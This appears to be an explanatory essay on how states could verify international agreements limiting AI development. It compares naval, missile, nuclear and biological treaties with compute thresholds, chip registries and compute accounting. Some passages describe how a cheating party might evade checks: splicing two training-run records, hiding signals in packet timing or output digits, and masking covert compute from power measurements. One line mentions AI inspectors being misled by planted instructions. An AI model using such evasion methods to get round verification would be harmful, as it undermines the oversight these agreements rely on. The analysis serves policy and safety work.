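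Random sampling is likely to miss a trick that Baker and colleagues describe, in which a prover joins the records of two training runs and presents them as one. Every segment passes recomputation except the one that contains the join. A verifier that recomputes 100 randomly chosen segments out of 10,000 has a 1 percent chance of picking that one. The remedy is to also check every segment with a test that needs little computation, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's numbers.

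### What engineers have shown so far

An auditor who recomputes an answer with the same model and the same request can get a slightly different result, because chips round numbers and do not always add them in the same order. The auditor then has to tell harmless noise from a false record. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method that compares each piece of the output with what a trusted copy of the model would produce from the same random starting point. With this method, an auditor can tell almost perfectly, within 300 tokens (words or parts of words), whether a provider has secretly used a heavily compressed version of the model. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the results of a small model, Qwen3 4B, by imitating the order in which the chips added the numbers.

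Network recording is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would hash all traffic between a data centre and the outside world and remove hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of data packets. They expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building unnoticed, but it would not prevent the work itself. Harack and colleagues also warn that a prover might still hide information in the last digits of ordinary-looking outputs.

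A verifier could also measure how much electricity the chips use and check whether the declared work accounts for it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that this works badly on its own. In the worst case, power readings from Nvidia's A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity, and a prover that planned its schedule carefully could hide at least 41 percent. Under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier repeat the declared work, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still be the work of 5,900 of them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies the problem using measurements from a newer Nvidia chip, the H200.

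Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots that now combine some of these parts. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with DiFR on one rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on racks of H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

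Verifying a few racks is still far from verifying a treaty. In 2025 Harack and colleagues knew of no system that let a prover keep its computations secret and later prove exactly and completely what they were. Cankaya lists parts that are still missing, including a traffic scrubber built into fixed circuits and AI inspectors that can judge whether a request was harmful without being misled by planted instructions. Baker and colleagues expect that provers could get around the technical checks until research advances substantially.

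All these methods also apply only to computers the verifier knows about, so satellites, spies or whistleblowers would still have to find any secret data centre.

### When one breach is enough

Better technology would raise q, the chance of detection, but q cannot exceed 1. If the gain from a breach is larger than any penalty the other parties can impose, even certain detection will not deter it. In the power-shift example, the gain from breaking a promise grew from 60 to 6,000. If the other parties could impose a penalty of at most 1,000, the state would break its promise even knowing that auditors would detect it.

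Some breaches are also hard to reverse. A state could copy a trained model and hide the copies before the first audit. Sanctions might persuade the state to delete the model, but nobody could be sure it had deleted every copy.

States seem to have understood this in earlier treaties. According to Harack and colleagues, states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. But they accepted a ban on biological weapons with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

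Checks after the fact therefore suit rules that a cheater would have to break many times to gain much. One example is a ban on using approved models for fraud or covert influence campaigns, because each violation adds a little to both the gain and the chance of detection. These checks are much less suited to a ban on training one decisive model. Cankaya is right that a verifier has to catch a hidden cheater only once, but a cheater could get the whole gain from a single undetected violation of such a ban.

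### Violation or fault?

When a recomputed answer does not match the record, the prover may have lied, or a machine may have made an error. If the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day and one honest computation in 100,000 fails to match, there will be about 36 false alarms a year. A state that cheats once can blame the mismatch on the same kind of error. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if the verifier accepts every excuse, and that the agreement soon collapses if it treats every error as a deliberate breach.

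Repeating the computation would sometimes show whether a failed check came from a random hardware error or from cheating, because a random error is unlikely to occur twice, while a false record fails every time. A bug in the audit software is harder to tell from cheating because it also recurs.

For cases that remain unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome steps. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, then request more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the prover switch off its chips during the investigation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on such a procedure in advance and to make sure it always ends in a finding of either error or malice, but does not say how the procedure would reach that finding.

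Even a proven violation may not show who was responsible, since a company could break the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, so that failing to report one would count as a sign of complicity.

Harack and colleagues illustrate why attribution matters by comparing wars with cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are far more common, and their victims often don't know who attacked them, whereas an invaded country does. The comparison offers some support for their point, but cyberattacks are also much cheaper than wars and would probably be more common even if victims always knew who was responsible.

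### Punishment that comes late or not at all

Deterrence also requires someone to act on the finding, and sanctions hurt the countries that impose them too. If r is the chance that the other parties respond to a proven breach, the condition becomes

q × r × C > G

Suppose the chance of detection is 90 percent, the chance of a response is 30 percent and the penalty is 200. The expected loss is 54, which is not enough to deter a state that stands to gain 60. Perfect detection would raise the loss only to 60, leaving this state indifferent. The parties would do better to make their response more certain, for example by agreeing on the sanctions beforehand.

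A response can also be certain and still come too late. In the virus data example, the sanctions began five months after the training. Heavy enough sanctions could still deter the developer, unless the model had by then made its owner strong enough to ignore them.

Harack and colleagues note that in nuclear verification, the time a state would need to make a weapon affects how often inspectors have to check. If a forbidden step in AI took three weeks, even weekly audits might leave the other parties only two weeks to respond, and few governments could agree on sanctions and make them effective in that time.

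## The case for limiting what takes long to build

When a forbidden step takes three weeks, faster audits can save only days. States can gain far more time to respond by forbidding something that takes longer. A battleship takes about three years to build, so a rival that notices the work early can act long before the ship puts to sea. Governments have made agreements to limit things that take long to build since 1922, with mixed results.

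### Battleships

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building huge warships at great expense. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because its navy minister saw that the Americans would have to shrink theirs too.

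With a few exceptions, the parties also promised not to start building new capital ships for ten years. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended this pause through 1936. After that, a country could start building a replacement when the old ship was 17 years old and bring it into service when the old ship was 20, which implies a build time of about three years.

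Several articles blocked shortcuts to a breakout. Countries had to strip surplus warships of their guns and other fighting equipment within six months, and sink them, break them up or turn them into targets within 18 months. They could not prepare merchant ships in peacetime to carry heavy guns. If war broke out, they could not seize a warship their yards were building for a foreign customer.

To secretly match the American fleet, Japan would have needed another 210,000 tons, or six ships of the largest permitted size. If its yards could start two a year and each took three years, the last pair would have been ready after 60 months. If the United States took six months to detect the work and 36 to finish ships of its own, the warning margin would have been 60 − 6 − 36, or 18 months. Japan's first two ships would have been ready six months before the American ones, but two extra ships would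 still have left Japan well behind.

The existing fleets therefore acted as a buffer. If the treaty had banned battleships altogether, those first two ships would have given Japan the only battle fleet in the world, and the margin would have been 36 − 6 − 36, or minus six months.

The treaty did not provide for inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites British, American and French officials who thought nobody could build a battleship without the world noticing. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty considered that unimportant because a large one would be noticed.

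States did evade the limits to some extent. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, the 10,000-ton ceiling on cruisers became the size every navy wanted, which set off a race to build cruisers that large. The article also reports that France exceeded its tonnage limit, then added another 35,000 tons less than three weeks before the treaty expired.

A country could leave the treaty only by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone at the end of 1936. It began the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and brought her into service in December 1941, seven years after the notice. Foreign navies knew that Japan was building battleships but badly underestimated their size. The United States began the *North Carolina* in October 1937 and had her in service by April 1941. For battleships, the warning came in time. But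 Japan opened the Pacific war with planes flown from carriers, and the treaty had capped the carriers but not the planes.

### Missile silos

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles. It wanted to inspect missile bases and space-launch sites, but the Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. Eight years later, in the SALT I agreement, the two countries froze their numbers of missile launchers without inspections.

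Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched the same types of rocket from similar pads for military and civilian purposes. By the early 1970s, its missiles sat in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. The satellites and missiles changed over the same few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

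The negotiators counted launchers because a satellite cannot see a missile in a warehouse but can see a silo, which is large and takes a long time to dig. If a silo takes 18 months to build, analysts need three months to be sure of it, and the other side needs 12 to respond, there are three months to spare. Silos are hard to hide even for a country that has signed no such treaty. In 2021, private researchers using commercial satellite pictures found more than 200 under construction in China.

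But a launcher limit gives warning only about launchers. SALT I did not cap the number of warheads on each missile, and both superpowers went on to replace single warheads with several, which they could do without building new silos.

Later treaties counted more things and checked them more closely. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how each side declared the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons, and the other checked the declarations with satellites and inspections. The declarations made breaches quicker to detect. Without them, an analyst who finds a missile in a forest has to work out whether it takes the total over the limit. If the owner has declared where every missile is, a missile found anywhere else is already evidence of a breach.

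Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, it also stopped exchanging data. American satellites could still count Russia's silos, and Russia would still have needed time to build more. A pledge about how Russia used its missiles would have had neither safeguard as soon as cooperation ended.

### Plutonium and uranium

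The IAEA has its own versions of build time and detection time for nuclear material. It starts from a significant quantity, roughly the amount that a state might be able to make one bomb from. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

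The IAEA also sets timeliness goals, which are the longest times that should pass before inspectors detect a diversion. Its 2001 glossary gives one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months if they are still inside used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The table compares these goals with the conversion times in the agency's 2022 glossary.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Time left for a response |
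|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | About −3 weeks |
| The same materials as compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | About −3 to −1 weeks |
| The same materials in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | −2 to 0 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year | −9 to 0 months |

An inspector who only just meets the goal leaves no time for a response in any row. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, finds the one-month goal puzzling for this reason. As a historical check on the conversion time, he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He adds that even the one-month goal is too short for diplomacy to stop a state, because the IAEA's staff could not write their report, and its board could not refer the matter to the UN Security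 Council, before the bomb parts were ready.

The table shows a bad case, because inspectors may arrive soon after a diversion and the IAEA's estimates assume that the state has already built every plant it needs and tested the rest of the bomb. A state without a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel would need longer. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that estimated a crude plant would take four to six months to build.

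Measurement errors also make plutonium harder to track than battleships, which can simply be counted. A plant that processes 80 tonnes of used fuel a year handles about 800 kilograms of plutonium. If its accounts are uncertain by 1 percent, 8 kilograms could disappear in a year without the loss clearly showing up in them.

The IAEA's findings are also about the past. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the agency's conclusion that all nuclear material in 75 states "remained in peaceful activities" that year. A state that keeps plutonium metal can receive that finding and still be about ten days from having bomb parts. Limits on the plants and the stockpile can provide warning that inspections alone cannot.

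### A year's warning from Iran

When the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was being negotiated, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months, by American estimates. The United States and its partners wanted at least a year's warning, so they chose limits that would extend this breakout time to a year or more.

Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The deal let it enrich with 5,060 of the oldest type for ten years. For 15 years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium compound.

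A rough calculation shows how these caps lead to the one-year figure. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Cochran quotes an estimate that 5,000 units a year are enough to make 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, about one bomb's worth by the IAEA's standard. Each of Iran's old centrifuges performed a little under one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would have needed somewhat more than a year starting from natural uranium. Using the permitted stockpile would have shortened that time.

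The stockpile limit was necessary because most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Enriching it to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A state with a large stock of 20 percent uranium could quickly produce enough material for a weapon, even with few centrifuges.

Suppose inspectors would have detected a breakout within a month and other governments needed another six months to apply effective pressure. Under these assumptions, the deal raised the margin from about minus four and a half months (2.5 − 1 − 6) to plus five months (12 − 1 − 6).

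This assumed that Iran had no secret plant. Cochran quotes an estimate that a modern centrifuge plant large enough for one bomb a year could fit into about 500 square metres, not much more than a basketball court, and use less than 100 kilowatts. Satellites would struggle to find such a plant. The deal therefore also let inspectors monitor the making of centrifuge parts for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25, so that Iran would have had to hide a whole chain of production to run one secretly.

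The limits broke down before they were due to expire. The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed them openly. It also cut back the inspectors' access and reached 60 percent enrichment in 2021. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days.

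A shorter breakout time also leaves fewer ways to respond. Governments can negotiate, impose sanctions and wait to see whether they work if they have a year, but can do little except bomb if they have 12 days. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Afterwards the IAEA could not verify what had become of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

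The IAEA reported Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium every few months, so foreign governments had plenty of warning that the breakout time was shrinking. They could not agree on a response that would reverse the trend.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has never had inspectors. Its negotiators would also have found it very hard to write a useful limit on the means of making those weapons.

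A vaccine factory and a germ-weapons factory can use the same tanks, nutrients and even microbes. The convention therefore bans microbes and toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification. An inspector who finds a tank of anthrax has to ask what it is for, because the owner may be making a vaccine. In practice, the ban depends on purpose, so it is closer to a pledge about conduct than to a cap on tonnage.

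Suppose a state could convert a vaccine plant to make weapons in three weeks, and inspectors visited every six months. Even if the inspectors could recognise a violation on sight, a state that began just after one visit could finish about five months before the next. Capping the number of production tanks would lengthen the build time only if states gave up much of their capacity to make medicines.

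The Soviet Union helped launch the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Western experts argued about the explanation for years. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Negotiations to add inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

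### How much the verifier has to see

Coe and Vaynman explain this pattern with a model in which one state may secretly arm and another watches. The first state complies if

[a + d × (1 − a)] × R ≥ a × G − k

Here a is the chance that a month of secret work succeeds, d is the chance that the other side detects a month's work, R is the reward for complying, G is the gain from having the new weapons, and k is the cost of the work. The expression in brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the other side detects the work or because the finished weapons reveal it. This version leaves out the discounting of future payoffs.

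Suppose G is 100, R is 20 and the work costs almost nothing. If a weapon takes 20 months on average, a is 5 percent, and the verifier has to detect 21 percent of attempts each month. If it takes just under seven months, a rises to 15 percent and the required detection rate to 71 percent. Cutting the build time to a third more than triples the required detection rate.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. They contrast it with a security requirement, which is that the verifier must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or rearm than to keep the agreement. The states cannot reach a deal if the verifier has to see more than the other state can safely show.

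Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff from the office that hid weapons work. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive visits. The United States took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003.

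Counting large objects can avoid much of this conflict. The British could count Japan's battleships without entering a shipyard, reading naval orders or learning how Japan would fight. To verify a promise about how Japan would use those ships, they would have needed its war plans, which no navy would show a rival. A verifier can therefore learn more about what a state will be able to do next year, while seeing fewer of its secrets, by checking a limit on capability than by checking a promise about use.

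Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. To verify a ban on making bomb material, inspectors would visit a few large plants that work slowly. If the ban covered only turning that material into weapons, they would have to search many military bases for a small, quick activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing. The second ban would require more intrusion and give less warning because it restricts a later step.

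Small or mobile weapons are harder to count from outside. When talks on intermediate-range missiles began in the early 1980s, the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later realised they could not accept such visits to their own factories. The 1987 treaty instead used more limited inspections. At one Soviet missile plant, the Americans could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was the banned type without learning the technical details of permitted ones.

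Coe and Vaynman also use the model to argue that a deal would be possible even where a breach was quick and the response slow, if monitoring were perfect and revealed no other secrets. This seems to contradict the need for a warning margin, but the victim would respond just as slowly without a deal, so signing one would leave it no worse off.

This assumes that the deal does not slow the response, but it easily can. During the long pause in battleship building, Britain lost much of its capacity to make armour and heavy gun mountings, and the shortage held back its rearmament in the late 1930s. A state that restrains itself under an agreement needs a positive margin, because it may have let its means of responding decay.

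### Weapons that look like civilian machines

Size and build time do not fully explain which agreements succeed. Vaynman and Volpe studied two properties of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and it also covers how fast one can become the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. A verifier has to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more unrelated secrets if the technology is highly integrated.

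| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles | Warships, tanks, aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel plants: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since the 1950s, cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

A nuclear fuel plant can supply a power station or a bomb programme, so inspectors have to go inside. States can tolerate this because inspectors learn little there about their tanks or aircraft. In the 1960s West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear technology, but it also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

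Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident of recognising one that carried a nuclear weapon. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites for many more purposes. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and verification was a major obstacle each time.

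The scheme fits the cases well, though Vaynman and Volpe used their own judgement to group the technologies, and only two ever reached the most favourable group. They accept that politics matters too, but a state's general attitude to treaties cannot explain why the Soviet Union both signed the 1987 missile treaty and violated the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

Limits on things that are slow to build and easy to see can also push competition towards things that are quicker to build or harder to see. Navies barred from building battleships built cruisers, and superpowers that had capped their launchers added warheads. A cap gives lasting assurance only if it also covers the substitutes, or if they are much less useful.

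### Nuclear lessons for AI

Baker uses the nuclear record to ask whether states could verify rules on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips. He finds that the strongest nuclear inspection system of each type had no known major failures. Verifiers caught all of the few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, though undiscovered violations would not appear in this record.

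Weaker verification systems have failed. Before the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on the sites that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb despite inspections, which shocked governments into strengthening them.

Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules could be reduced to a size that states have managed before, but only with preparation. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without revealing what their owners use them for. Governments would also need to set up a modest inspection system early and be able to extend its powers quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all started small and expanded. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear site in a country, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range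 ones.

Baker estimates that inspecting large data centres could be about as cheap as nuclear inspections, or cheaper. On secrecy, he points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy plants are, and that Washington and Moscow even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases.

These are good reasons to think that inspectors could get in and check the hardware, but weaker evidence that a warning would come in time. Baker's examples are rules on training, such as stopping a run if the model becomes too good at cyberattacks, and a state could break such a rule with chips it already had. An agreement would have to limit the chips themselves to give the kind of warning the battleship treaty gave. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic than Baker and expect AI to fall into the same group as biotechnology.

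### After detection, what?

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what would happen after a state caught another cheating. His RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) argued that the risk of detection would deter a violator only if it feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out the two kinds of military response that Iklé described. Restorative measures bring back the balance that would have existed without the agreement, for example by building the same weapon. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off. Iklé thought restoration alone was a poor deterrent, because a violator would break even if caught and gain if not.

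A long build time makes this problem easier to solve. Suppose a breach is worth 60 and the chance of detection is 90 percent. If the breach is quick, the violator keeps the 60 even when caught, so the penalty has to exceed 60 ÷ 0.9, or about 67. If the breach is slow and the other side can cancel the gain before it arrives, the violator keeps the 60 only if it escapes detection, which happens one time in ten. Its expected gain is then 6, so a penalty of about 7 is enough to deter it, and the money wasted on half-built ships might be penalty enough.

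All of this depends on the other side acting in the time it has. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, but did not leave the treaty until 2019, by which time Russia had deployed the missile. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

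A further difficulty, Roberts points out, is that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Governments that feel no danger also find it easier to question the evidence than to join sanctions, especially when the accuser has been wrong before. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many of its friends, and Roberts thinks the episode damaged its credibility in later disputes.

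## Compute thresholds and limits on chips

A state can exceed a training threshold by running the chips it already has for longer, whereas a navy had to build more ships to exceed the tonnage limits of 1922. Both limits put a number on something a rival fears, but a training threshold on its own is a pledge about how a state will use its existing chips. The warning it gives depends on how many chips the state has.

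### How long a forbidden run takes

Engineers can estimate the length of a training run by dividing the number of operations by the rate at which the chips perform them:

training time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed here is the most operations one chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the chip reaches in practice. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point for AI chips, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴.

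Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. On 1,000 H100s, a run of that size would take 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table gives times for other numbers of chips and two higher thresholds.

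| Number of H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, so each run takes about 40 percent as long. Under these assumptions, 16 chips need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 chips need little more than a day.

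A rival that needs a week to respond cannot stop a state with 10,000 chips, even if it detects the run immediately. The run takes three days and the response takes seven, so the margin is minus four days. Under the same ban, the rival's margin against a state with only 16 chips is almost five years.

The formula also shows how few chips each party could own if the others wanted a long warning. One H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, so 79 of them can reach a threshold of 10²⁴ in that time. For a forbidden run to take a year, an agreement would have to limit each party to about 80 chips in total, worth roughly $2.5 million at 2025 prices. If the threshold were 10²⁶, each party could keep about 7,900. Lowering the threshold forbids more runs but also lets a violator with the same number of chips exceed it sooner.

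Scher and colleagues set their threshold below the level at which they expected models to become dangerous, given the training methods of mid-2025, so a state could pass it without having a dangerous model. If models became dangerous at 10²⁶ operations, a state with 10,000 chips would break the rule after three days but would need nine and a half months to train a dangerous model. This gap would act as a buffer, as the existing battle fleets did in the 1920s. Its size is a guess, because Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Better algorithms would shrink the gap.

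### Thresholds in present law

The compute thresholds now in law determine which developers must give information to the authorities or the public, but they do not cap training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, the law's term for potential large-scale harm, unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or foreseeing that it will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*.

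California, New York and Illinois all require AI developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same threshold, but the federal government has since rescinded the order. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). Congress has passed nothing comparable. One federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set duties according to what a system can do, in the version introduced in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

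Legislators have already revised some of these definitions. New York's original law also applied a cost test of $100 million and covered models that learn from a larger model's outputs. Amendments signed in March 2026 dropped both, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says that New York and California count later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into two. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which is based on 2023 technology, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

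A developer can break these laws without rebuilding anything, just by not sending in a form, and the authorities may find out only later. With 100,000 H100s, it could reach the European compute threshold in about three days, so a run that began soon after it was planned could end before the notice was due. Fines may still deter a company that wants to stay in business, but they don't deter a government running its own secret project, because no regulator would fine it.

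### What a violator would have to rebuild

Suppose a state owns 10,000 H100s and wants to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. An agreement could first require it to declare any large run in advance. But a dishonest state could start without waiting for an answer and finish in three days. The rule would still help its rivals recognise a breach, because an undeclared run, like an undeclared missile, would itself be a violation.

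The next step is a registry of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one in which data-centre operators list the AI chips they own and where they keep them, and update the list when they sell any. Inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of the listed chips was there. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in less than a year. A rival could use the registry to work out, for example, that a state could train a forbidden model in three days. That would be useful to know, but the registry would not delay the state, which would have nothing to rebuild before it began training.

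Governments could also move the chips into a few declared sites and watch them constantly, with cameras inside and checks at the exits. The run would still take three days, but detection might take an hour instead of months. The response could also be faster, because a rival would know which buildings to sabotage or bomb. If it could act within two days, the margin would be about one day (3 − 0 − 2), but few governments would want to rely on a plan that gave them two days to decide on an attack.

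A cap on cluster size would lengthen the build time. If no site could hold more than 16 H100s, the state would have to bring 625 small clusters together, connect them, and find about 12 megawatts of power. If that took three months, the build time would grow from three days to a little over three months, and the deliveries and electrical work might reveal the project.

But the state might be able to train without moving the chips. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many sites. In their example, 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each do the work of one with 100,000, and they think a state could afford this even if it cost 30 percent more. The cap would then have to cover the total number of chips as well, because a state with 100 chips needs nine and a half months for the run however it arranges them.

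Limits on production stop that total from growing. They don't affect the 10,000 existing chips, though AI chips usually last only a few years. To get more, the state would have to increase its output, which might take months if it has an idle plant. If it doesn't, it would need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and high-speed memory that comes mostly from two or three companies. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking such parts could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

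Scher and colleagues would control chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips because they worry about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry, and then leaves. Under their draft, members could normally buy chips from each other, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China.

Of these measures, only destroying the chips would immediately rule out the three-day run. The state would need 10,000 new chips before it could begin, which might take months if the factories were still standing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments also dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, over three times as long as it took to build a battleship.

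### Three things to verify

Scher and Thiergart organise their report around three questions states might ask about each other: where the AI chips are, whether known chips are taking part in a large training run, and whether a model under evaluation is the one its owner actually uses. They assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and want verification and enforcement to make violations far harder for it, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. For the state with 10,000 chips, that would mean nine and a half months instead of three days.

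Verifiers can learn little about what a state could do next year unless they know where its chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above ten megawatts. Most of them do little or no AI work, and some run secret government networks that no state would open to inspectors. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

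Inspectors could begin counting chips almost immediately, if governments let them in. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies, since the delay shows roughly how far away it is. Scher and Thiergart expect this location check to take two to four years to develop. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location by making another chip answer in its place.

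Checking what known chips are doing is harder. In compute accounting, an operator could log its work, have inspectors verify parts of the log, and then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its operator would have to account for more than 90 percent of them to rule out a forbidden run of that size that month. An operator with 100,000 chips would have to account for more than 99 percent.

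Unexplained hours also add up, so if 5 percent went unexplained every month, the smaller site could complete a forbidden run in two months. Scher and Thiergart also consider simpler methods, such as measuring power use or using cables too slow for large-scale training. But even flawless accounting covers only work the chips have already done or are doing now.

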